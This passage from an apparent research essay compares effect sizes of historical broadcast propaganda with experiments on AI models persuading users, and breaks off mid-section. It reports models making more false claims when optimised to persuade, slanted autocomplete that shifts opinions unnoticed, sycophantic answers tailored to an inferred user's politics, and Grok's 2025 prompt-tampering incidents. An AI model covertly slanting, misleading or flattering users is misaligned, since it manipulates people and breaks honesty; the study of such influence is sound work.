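CNN gave much of its time to the coronavirus pandemic, while Fox News concentrated on violent protests and the dangers of a victory for Joe Biden, the Democratic presidential candidate. After a month, the viewers who had switched were 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people could suffer from long Covid, and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better. They were 11 points less likely to say that it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters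 than to deal with the virus.

The viewers also became less likely to agree that Fox News would report it if President Trump did something bad. Most were committed Republicans who had watched the channel for years, and they noticed what it left out only after seeing what a rival covered. Their opinions of the candidates changed much less than their beliefs about events and about which issues mattered.

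When the payments ended, most of the American viewers went back to Fox News, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared. The Chinese students, by contrast, had kept reading foreign news. One likely reason is that the students were unfamiliar with foreign news, whereas the American viewers already knew of CNN and had rejected it. Brief encouragement can get people to keep using a source that was unfamiliar to them, but they will probably stop using one they dislike or distrust once the payments end.

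Rivals therefore correct a dominant source most reliably when people come across them without looking, as many Russians did with NTV on an ordinary television set. They can also correct it when people already distrust the dominant source and want an alternative, as left-leaning Italians did after 2001. They help least when people are satisfied with the dominant source and it influences them mainly by leaving things out, because they then see no reason to check.

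## How far the broadcast estimates can be trusted and compared

NTV's estimated effect on Russian votes was more than ten times Fox News's estimated effect on American votes. That comparison means little unless the two studies measured similar things and both estimates are roughly accurate. The same is true of comparisons involving the other main estimates.

| Case | Length of exposure | Outcome | Coverage effect | Persuasion rate | How long it lasted |
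|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government German radio, 1930 | Over a year | Nazi vote | −4.1 points | 36.8% | Unknown; the message reversed in 1933 |
| Nazi radio, 1933 | Five weeks | Nazi vote | +2.9 points | 9.8% | Unknown |
| RTLM, 1993–94 | Up to a year | People prosecuted | +62–69% with full coverage | — | Unknown |
| West German television | Most of viewers' lives | Regime support, scale of 1 to 4 | +0.12 to +0.16 | — | Unknown |
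| West German advertising | Decades | Spending on a type of product | +1.5% per daily minute of advertising | — | Gone by 1998 |
| Early access to Mediaset | About three extra years | Forza Italia vote | +0.9 points | — | 1994 to 2008 |
| More channels in Piedmont, 2010 | Under six months | Vote for Berlusconi's coalition | −4.5 to −7.1 points | 17% (dissuaded) | Measured once |
| NTV in Russia, 1999 | One campaign | Vote for Unity | −8.9 points | — | Measured once |
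| Fox News, 2000 | Up to four years | Republican vote | +0.4 to +0.7 points | 3–28% | Seems to have grown until 2008 |

Only the rows on votes share a scale, and even they are based on slightly different comparisons. The German figures compare the actual country with a hypothetical Germany without radio. The figures for NTV and Fox News compare places with and without the channel. The Mediaset figure compares places that got the network early with places that got it late, which is a much smaller difference in exposure. Dividing each effect by the length of exposure would not make them comparable, because nobody knows whether a third year of watching adds as much as the first.

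Prosecutions are counts, so a 65% rise could mean 13 more in a village that had 20 or 65 more in a village that had 100. A shift of 0.15 on a four-point scale of regime support has no equivalent in votes, because East Germans had no free elections. Persuasion rates should make results easier to compare, but the range for Fox News alone includes the rates for both Nazi radio and Piedmont.

### Effects that reach the whole country

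Every coverage effect in the table leaves out any nationwide effect, a change common to places with and without a signal. Suppose a station raises support for a party by five percentage points where people can receive it. Listeners also talk to relatives and coworkers elsewhere, which raises support by three points in places without a signal. A researcher who compares the two groups of places finds a difference of two points. If the signal covers 90% of the population, the station has raised national support by 4.8 points, but multiplying the two-point difference by 90% gives only 1.8.

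The comparison can also overstate the station's effect. If people without the signal resent the station's influence and their support for the party drops by one point, a five-point effect on people with the signal appears as six. Resentment around Dresden, where people could not get Western television, may be a real example.

Researchers can estimate local spillovers. Of the 51,000 genocide participants whose involvement Yanagizawa-Drott attributed to RTLM, he attributed 16,000 to reception in nearby villages, which a simpler comparison would have missed. He could not estimate an effect that reached every village, such as one that arose because the station helped hard-liners in the capital. Comparing the whole country before and after a broadcast would capture such an effect, but also the effects of everything else that happened during that time. In Germany in early 1933, that included the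 Reichstag fire and the arrest of the Communist leaders.

This problem is worst for a true monopoly. People outside a minor station's reach hear little about it, but even people without a receiver get much of a monopoly broadcaster's message secondhand, because newspapers repeat it, officials assume everyone knows it and neighbors discuss it. Natural experiments also need places without coverage for comparison, so they reveal least about broadcasters whose signal reached everyone.

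A persuasion rate from a natural experiment may not apply to the whole population, because it describes people who tune in only when a signal is available. Suppose these people are half the population, and the message persuades 10% of those who don't already agree with it. Another 20% are eager listeners who would find a way to hear the station wherever they lived, and the remaining 30% are reluctant and avoid it. If the message would persuade 4% of the eager group and 1% of the reluctant group, and all three groups contain the same share of people who disagree, the rate for everyone is 6.1%. A monopoly also reaches much of the reluctant group, so the 10% would overstate its power. But reluctant audiences are sometimes easier to persuade. Most of the Beijing students with free access to foreign news ignored it, but those whom the researchers paid to follow it changed their views considerably.

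### When neighboring places resemble each other

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. Researchers divide the estimate by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and usually call a result significant if t is above about 2, which should happen about one time in 20 when there is no real effect. The usual calculation treats each town as independent evidence. But neighboring towns share employers, churches and history, so the hundredth town in a region adds much less information than the first.

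In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) show how misleading t-statistics can be when nearby places resemble each other. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated values, each similar to the corresponding value in nearby towns. Without a correction for geography, the t-statistic for the relationship between the two values was above 2 in 38% of the simulations and above 4 in 8%. In data like these, 250 towns provide about as much information about an average as 12 unrelated towns would. A large t-statistic is often the best defense against the suspicion that a researcher picked a convenient set of controls, because it is hard to reach 4 or 5 that way, but spatial noise (random variation that is similar in nearby places) can easily produce values that large.

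Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 studies that explain modern outcomes by events in the distant past. Once they removed broad regional trends and adjusted the standard errors, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level. An earlier paper, *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019), analyzed 27 such studies and found that, in most of them, random spatial noise often explained the outcome better than the real historical variable did.

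One of the 30 studies connects the pogroms of the Black Death to antisemitism in Nazi Germany. After the correction, the probability that noise alone would produce a link this strong rises from about 1% to 7%. Conley and Kelly stress that such a result doesn't disprove the link, since the data may be too weak to measure it. But Adena and colleagues use the same medieval record to measure prior beliefs, so the result is another reason for caution about their finding that Nazi radio backfired in towns without a medieval pogrom.

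Studies that rely on hills to block signals are less vulnerable than these historical studies because the blocked areas form irregular patterns. Yanagizawa-Drott, like Durante and colleagues, also compares places only within small areas, which removes most regional trends. The East German studies are much more vulnerable because the places without Western television form just two clusters. In the worst case, the 25 such counties in Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka's data provide little more evidence than two counties would.

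Correcting standard errors only for distance may not be enough, because places far apart can also be alike. In *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation*, DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues (2025) give the example of San Francisco, which resembles New York more than it resembles rural counties. They used dozens of other outcomes, such as income and poverty, to find which places tend to have correlated outcomes. In their simulation, ordinary standard errors were half as large as they should have been, and the common remedy of grouping counties by state barely helped. When they applied their method to seven published studies of American counties, the standard error grew in every one, by a median of 39%. For a study of film screenings, it grew by 26%, but another established method more than doubled it, so the size of the right correction is uncertain.

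A rough test is to widen the margins of error in the broadcast studies by the same 39%. The 95% confidence interval for pro-government German radio in 1930 would go from 1.5–6.7 points to about 0.5–7.7, and the interval for Mediaset in 1994 from 0.4–1.3 to about 0.2–1.5. Both effects would remain statistically significant. RTLM's effect on militia violence in nearby villages and Western television's effect on attacks against foreigners would narrowly lose significance. The interval for Nazi radio in 1933 already reaches roughly zero. This test is too harsh on any study that already adjusts for geography, because the 39% is relative to standard errors without that adjustment.

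### Which results reach print

Significant results are easier to publish than null ones, so published estimates exaggerate effects even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a broadcast really raises a party's vote by one percentage point, and many teams study it with a standard error of one point. An estimate must be about two points or more to be significant. About 17% of the teams will get one that large, and those estimates will average 2.5 points. If only those teams publish, readers will think the broadcast was two and a half times as effective as it was. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the same process would exaggerate the effect by only about 5%.

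The least trustworthy estimates are therefore those barely larger than their margin of error, such as those for Nazi radio in 1933 and for attacks on foreigners. The Mediaset estimate for 1994 is almost four times its standard error, so selective publication alone would have inflated it very little.

Analysts also choose which places to include, which controls to add and how to separate covered places from uncovered ones, and even honest choices can change the estimate a lot. Durante and colleagues' estimates for early Mediaset in 1994 ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 points depending on which towns they compared. Jun and Lee give an example from a study of whether a ruling on vaccination provoked anti-vaccine discourse. The persuasion rate was at least 6.3% with the conventional method and at least 14.3% after a correction for small-sample bias. Both figures come from the same data, so readers shown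 only one would not know how much the choice of method mattered.

Researchers can limit this freedom by publishing their plan before they see the data. That works for a new experiment, but is less convincing for a study of an old election whose results anyone can look up.

### What larger collections of experiments suggest

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps show how much a typical published effect might shrink. The most relevant recent one, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), covers randomized experiments on stories in radio, television and film. In 63 comparisons with people who got no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion past about 59% of people who had not seen or heard the story.

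The average was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.30. Someone who relied on the laboratory results would therefore expect about three times the influence found in the field. Publication bias is probably not the main reason, since small studies in the collection did not have larger effects than big ones. People have to pay attention to the program in a laboratory, while at home they can talk through it or leave the room.

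Programs made only to entertain had about the same effect as programs designed to teach (0.24 and 0.23). This makes it more plausible that Mediaset's light entertainment could change its viewers. The effect on attitudes was 0.28, while the effect on perceived norms was 0.06 and not statistically significant. Paluck found the opposite pattern in Rwanda, where a radio drama changed perceived norms more than personal beliefs. Paluck's result may not be typical, but only eight of the studies measured norms, too few to settle the question.

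Studies of election campaigns are less encouraging. Kalla and Broockman, who also ran the experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, nine of them their own. In general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, contact almost always failed to persuade a meaningful number of voters. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people talk about fake news, reports Kalla and Broockman's most likely estimate as one voter persuaded in 800, and their optimistic estimate as one in 175. Campaigns could persuade people months before the vote, but the effect disappeared before election day.

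Persuasion effects look much larger when measured immediately. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a whole archive of campaigns' own advertising tests, so selective publication could not distort the results. The average advertisement moved vote choice by roughly one to two percentage points when people answered right after seeing it. The election-day estimate of one voter in 800 is about 0.1 points, so an effect measured immediately may be ten or more times the effect on election day, although the two collections of experiments tested different kinds of contact.

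Effects on turnout also depend on the setting. According to *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, the effects of visits, calls, letters and text messages are 33% to 76% smaller in prominent elections than in obscure ones.

None of these discounts applies directly to a broadcaster. A campaign's letter is one brief message among many, including letters from the other side. The Nazis had five weeks of radio on a network that their opponents could not use. The broadcast studies also measured actual votes, so they don't need a correction for differences between laboratory and real-life behavior. The remaining reason to discount their estimates is exaggeration from selective publication and the choice of method. A reader could reasonably halve the least precise estimates, such as the one for Nazi radio in 1933. The estimates for Mediaset and for German radio in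 1930 need a smaller discount.

### Does mass persuasion mostly fail?

Researchers disagree about what the estimates mean, even when the numbers are right. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that mass persuasion mostly fails because people are naturally skeptical. In UnHerd's summary of his argument, neither Hitler's speeches nor other Nazi propaganda convinced most people who heard it, and even people who insist that the earth is flat keep that belief separate from the rest of their lives. Danning, citing Mercier, says propaganda is much weaker than policymakers have assumed, and adds that it often works only on people who already lean toward its message. In one of Danning's examples, broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism.

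If Mercier is right, broadcasts should rarely change firm opinions, have more effect on people who are undecided, and fail or backfire among opponents. Much of the evidence fits this. Hitler's rallies changed few votes, and two of the three largest effects on votes in the table concern parties that were new or had suddenly grown, the Nazis in 1930 and Unity in 1999. Russian television in Ukraine won over sympathizers and left opponents unmoved or more hostile. Danning also mentions a study in which Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio had more support for extreme nationalist parties.

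Other findings are harder for this view to explain. Berlusconi's coalition was well established by 2010, yet it lost several points in Piedmont when viewers got more channels. Italians had known for about 16 years who owned Mediaset, but many older viewers still seem to have trusted its news too much. Committed Fox News viewers changed some of their beliefs about the pandemic after watching CNN for a month. Skepticism also does little to stop broadcasts from coordinating what people do. Danning points out that during a war, people may act on a warning they doubt, because ignoring a true warning would be far worse than heeding a false one.

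On the opposing view, most people don't change their minds, but small effects can still decide close contests and can build up over time. If one voter in 200 switches sides in a two-party race, the gap between the parties changes by one percentage point. The effect of Fox News in 2000 was about that size, easily enough to decide such a close election. Mercier's claim about the typical person can still be true, because a broadcaster can change who governs without persuading most people.

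If effects accumulate, influence should grow with years of exposure and outlast the broadcasts. Martin and Yurukoglu's estimates for Fox News grew steeply between 2000 and 2008. PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* describes newer research that uses the same arbitrary differences in channel numbering, with data from 2000 to 2020.

A channel may also gradually change which issues people care about. In the podcast *How media incentives stoked the culture war* (Grossmann, 2025), the researchers Aakaash Rao and Shakked Noy trace this to ratings, because cable channels gain viewers when they cover cultural conflict and lose them when they cover economics. Where cable news reached more people, the public came to rank crime, immigration, race and gender above the economy.

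The evidence that effects outlast exposure is weaker. The effect of West German advertising disappeared once everyone had seen the same advertisements, and most of the effect of watching CNN was gone two months after viewers stopped being paid to watch it. Early access to Mediaset helped Berlusconi for 14 years, but probably in part because older viewers were still watching its news.

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, directly tested whether the effects of partisan news accumulate. They showed Americans partisan articles about legalizing marijuana or breaking up large technology companies, and some of the effect on opinion lasted more than a week. They could not establish whether a second article added to the effect of the first, and concluded that an experiment large enough to find out would be practically impossible.

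Fading would also limit how much a broadcaster's effect can build up. Suppose a channel adds 0.1 points to a party's support every week, and a tenth of the accumulated gain fades each week. The gain then approaches one point but never exceeds it, however long people watch. If the channel closes, half of the gain disappears in about seven weeks. But a dominant broadcaster normally stays on the air, so it could maintain the full point through successive elections even though no single broadcast had a lasting effect.

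## What experiments show about AI models' influence on opinion

Researchers can randomly assign who talks to an AI model and which side the model takes, whereas nobody could randomly assign which Germans heard Hitler on the radio. Experiments on AI therefore avoid the main worry about the broadcast studies, that places with and without a signal may have differed in some other way. Their weakness is that a short conversation that participants are paid to have may have little in common with how people normally use AI.

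Most of the experiments measure deliberate persuasion, in which researchers instruct a model to change someone's mind. Fewer measure incidental influence, in which people ask a model for information or help with a task and its response happens to be slanted. Incidental influence is closer to the influence of a dominant broadcaster, since many people turned on RTLM or West German television for entertainment and were also exposed to political content.

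### Conversations designed to persuade

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British participants between December 2024 and May 2025. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the statement in writing with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again.

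On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no such conversation, and 15.2 points further among people who initially disagreed with the model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Some participants only read a 200-word message by the same model. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved it 52% more. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points, so most of the effect didn't depend on conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may not conflict, because the second study was smaller and could easily have missed a three-point gain from conversation.

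Hause Lin and colleagues published a similar study of elections at the same time. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In experiments with 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

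Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and that effects also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effect in the presidential race was probably smaller partly because few Americans were still undecided about Trump by 2024. Several of the largest effects in the broadcast studies also involved parties or questions that were new to voters.

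The models had more effect on opponents than on supporters, the opposite of Russian television in Ukraine. This may be partly because someone who already rates a candidate at 95 can raise that rating by only five points. Opponents of a broadcaster can also switch it off, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid to take part.

A one-point shift on these scales is not a one-percentage-point shift in the vote. A Trump voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris has shifted by more than the study's average but will still vote for Trump. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly addresses this problem by measuring what people did after the conversation, such as signing a petition, and reports sizable effects on behavior.

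### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Telling a model to present many facts and much evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling did less well, and appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, although tailored propaganda is one of the most common fears about AI.

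Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size and differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. A model's persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on choices its developer makes after initial training. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine by having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies each time.

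The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% passing a check by another AI model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is about three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

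The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

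Lin and colleagues also found that models became much less persuasive when they could not use facts. In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Prat's biased owner misled this way by broadcasting only true stories that favored one candidate, which a fact-checker would not flag.

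### Slanted help with ordinary tasks

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favor one answer. Its suggestions changed what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

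*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan 2026) describes two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools while an AI model suggested phrases in favor of it, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterward, they favored testing by nearly half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. That is nearly an eighth of the scale's range, slightly more than the average effect of the conversations designed to persuade people in Britain.

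About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect than the suggestions. The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks in advance and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved toward the slant of the suggestions, whether liberal or conservative.

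AI summaries now appear above the results of many web searches. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the average effect of a story in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only the summaries that stressed harms also had a clear effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

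Search users rarely check an AI summary against its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) follows the browsing of 900 Americans for a month and finds that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1% of visits. Links to rival accounts would therefore do little to correct a slanted summary.

One experiment shows how slant can enter a factual answer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) secretly gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, and four in five began by asking what the subject was. They also acted as a mayor dividing a city's budget. Democrats who discussed the budget with the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans'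 services 5.5 points more. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative version's responses focused more on safety and the liberal version's more on fairness.

### Models with no instructions to take sides

In all of these experiments, the researchers slanted the tool on purpose. A company might do the same, but an ordinary user is more likely to use a model that nobody has instructed to argue for a position.

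In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, most participants discussed the proposal for three minutes with a model chosen because its survey answers on that topic were among the most liberal or most conservative. The researchers told some models to argue for that side and told the rest only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.

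The models instructed to argue moved people 10.6 percentage points more than those without such instructions, whose estimated effect of −0.2 points was indistinguishable from zero. A model's political leaning, as measured by a survey, therefore did not detectably influence people who just talked to it.

The result rules out a large effect, but not a small one. The paper gives the margin of error as odds ratios, which convert to a range of roughly −2 to +1.5 percentage points at the same rate as its other results. Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points in towns where it was available, and the study would probably not have detected an effect of that size from a three-minute chat.

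Other evidence on models without such instructions is mixed. Dolan (2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of history subtly shifted people's social and political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. Many people know little about a given historical event but have heard the arguments about gun control for years, which could explain why the summaries had an effect and the conversations did not.

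Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave randomly chosen California voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide for the state's 2024 ballot measures, while others used an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. An AI model can apparently inform people without pushing them in one direction, at least when it works from a source written to be neutral.

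### Noticing the slant

People often fail to notice that an AI tool is slanted. In the newer autocomplete experiments, three-quarters of those who saw the slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of those who used a slanted model recognized the slant, but the model seemed to influence them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

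Telling participants about the slant did not reduce the shift in opinion in the autocomplete study either, whether the researchers warned them before they wrote or informed them immediately afterward.

Warnings have worked better when a model argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, which tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favored sources from the party they opposed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a short general warning offers some protection.

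The difference may arise because people in a debate know which arguments come from the model and can discount them. Someone who writes with autocomplete mixes the model's arguments with their own and may no longer be able to tell them apart. Older Italians seem to have had a similar difficulty with Mediaset's news.

Warnings also have a downside. In the economics experiment, the warning about ChatGPT's political leaning made people less likely to accept a correction that was probably right. ChatGPT had been instructed to stay truthful and was arguing for a view that most economists share.

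### How deployed models lean

Aldahoul and colleagues put 46 policy questions from a large American election survey to more than 40 models. Every model's overall position was on the Democratic side. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than those of the average strong Democrat, while only about 3% were more conservative than those of the average strong Republican. The models looked more moderate when the researchers had them vote on bills from Congress.

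Much of the models' political leaning seems to come from the later stages of training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The earlier versions were mostly near the political center, and all three moved left after this training, close to the average strong Democrat. The study covered only three models, so the pattern may not hold for every developer.

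Survey questions force a model to choose a side, which users rarely ask it to do. So the researchers took real political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in its early years and put them to five newer models. Three other AI models then judged the answers to 883 of those questions.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
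| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

Most answers were neutral, so the slant users see is much weaker than the survey results suggest. This may be why the models that weren't instructed to argue had no detectable effect on opinion. But the judges agreed with one another only modestly, and if they lean left, they may have classified mildly liberal answers as neutral. Grok's average combines conservative leanings on war and surveillance with liberal ones on criminal justice and economics.

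The models' survey positions were fairly stable when Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instructions, although several models refused to answer when asked for their view as an AI. Earlier research found that the language of a question can also change a model's leaning.

What a model infers about the user matters more. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds that a model that seems progressive on a standard test gives recognizably conservative answers when it infers that the user is conservative. Hints that the user was a conservative shifted answers about eight times as far as hints that the user was a progressive Democrat. The paper suggests that models already treat an anonymous person asking standard test questions as a progressive.

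A broadcaster has to send everyone the same program, so it pleases some listeners and annoys others. A model that adapts to each user could strengthen opposite views in different people at the same time. It would then mostly reinforce views people already hold, and an average across all users might show no effect.

### Grok's sudden changes in 2025

German radio reversed its political line within days of Hitler's appointment. An AI company can change its model's answers even faster by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's question.

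For several hours starting on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. The genocide claim is false, but Musk had made similar accusations against South African politicians.

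xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes it as saying the change had circumvented its review process. SpaceDaily reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for biased answers in February.

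In July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This time, xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A computer scientist told NPR that changes to Grok appeared to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic material from its training data.

The May change was easy to notice because it affected answers about baseball. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users would have had much more trouble noticing it, and outsiders would have needed a record of earlier answers to prove it. Researchers at MIT kept such a record during the 2024 American election campaign. Tech Brew (2025) reports that they asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers.

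### Natural experiments on access to AI

The broadcast studies relied on gaps in access, but AI models have few such gaps because anyone with an internet connection can use them and they usually change for all users at once. The Grok incident in May is of little use for measuring influence because it affected every user and lasted only hours.

Italy came closest when its government banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until the ban ended. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to compare software developers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal, but it does not measure political beliefs. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds a jump in Italian searches for software that hides a user's location, which suggests that many people soon got around the block. The most enthusiastic users probably tried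 hardest to do so, so a study of beliefs would mainly capture the ban's effect on less interested users.

The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in different countries at different times. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as a comparison group for the United States, Britain and Canada. The tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how well the petitions did. This is a sound natural experiment on access to AI, but it measures petitions and their outcomes, not people's beliefs.

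*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs. It compares political posts on the discussion site Reddit in the three months after ChatGPT's release with posts from the same season a year earlier. The later posts were more ideologically polarized but less hostile. ChatGPT may have caused this, but the comparison can't separate its effects from other changes between the two winters, including the American midterm elections of November 2022. ChatGPT may also have written parts of the later posts, so their style could have changed even if the users' views hadn't.

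No known natural experiment measures how access to AI affects people's political beliefs. A company could make one possible by introducing a new model or default setting in randomly chosen regions first, while researchers surveyed people in every region. Researchers could also pay a random group of non-users to use an AI model for several months, much as Chen and Yang encouraged students in Beijing to read foreign news.

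### What short, paid experiments leave out

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such demanding discussions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 4.3 million conversations that users had shared publicly, finds that politics comes up regularly but in a minority of conversations, and that most political requests are practical. People ask for help understanding an issue or writing something more often than they express their opinions. The writing experiments are therefore a better guide to ordinary use than the debates, although people who share their conversations may not be typical.

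Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made them warier, or it may have led some to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The autocomplete experiments reduced this second problem by hiding the important questions among unrelated ones.

In an election campaign, voters also hear the other side reply. In the experiments, each participant heard a model argue for one side and usually answered the survey without hearing the other. This difference can matter a great deal, since campaign advertisements probably have a far smaller effect by election day than right after viewing. Follow-ups after a month suggest that the effects of conversations with AI may fade more slowly, but these surveys measured ratings of an issue or a candidate, which are easier to change than votes.

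The experiments could also understate AI's influence because they measure one or two sessions with an unfamiliar tool, while many people consult the same model every day about work, health or money and may come to trust it. Xu and colleagues found that AI summaries generally had more effect on people who already trusted AI. Someone who trusts a model because it gave good advice about a spreadsheet might give its answer about a tax proposal more weight than the same answer from an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, so they can't show whether small influences add up, fade between conversations or cancel out as users consult other sources.

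## From broadcast effect sizes to a widely used AI model

An AI model with hundreds of millions of users could change public opinion even if it persuaded only a few percent of them. The effects measured for broadcasters offer one way to estimate by how much. The argument has five premises:

1. One model takes a large attention share.
2. Its slant is consistent across users.
3. Each exposed person shifts by about as much as a broadcaster's audience did.
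4. Rival sources and personal contacts do not undo the shift.
5. The shift lasts.

If all five premises hold, the model shifts the views of a whole population. If any premise is only partly true, the expected shift is smaller but not zero.

### How much attention one model gets

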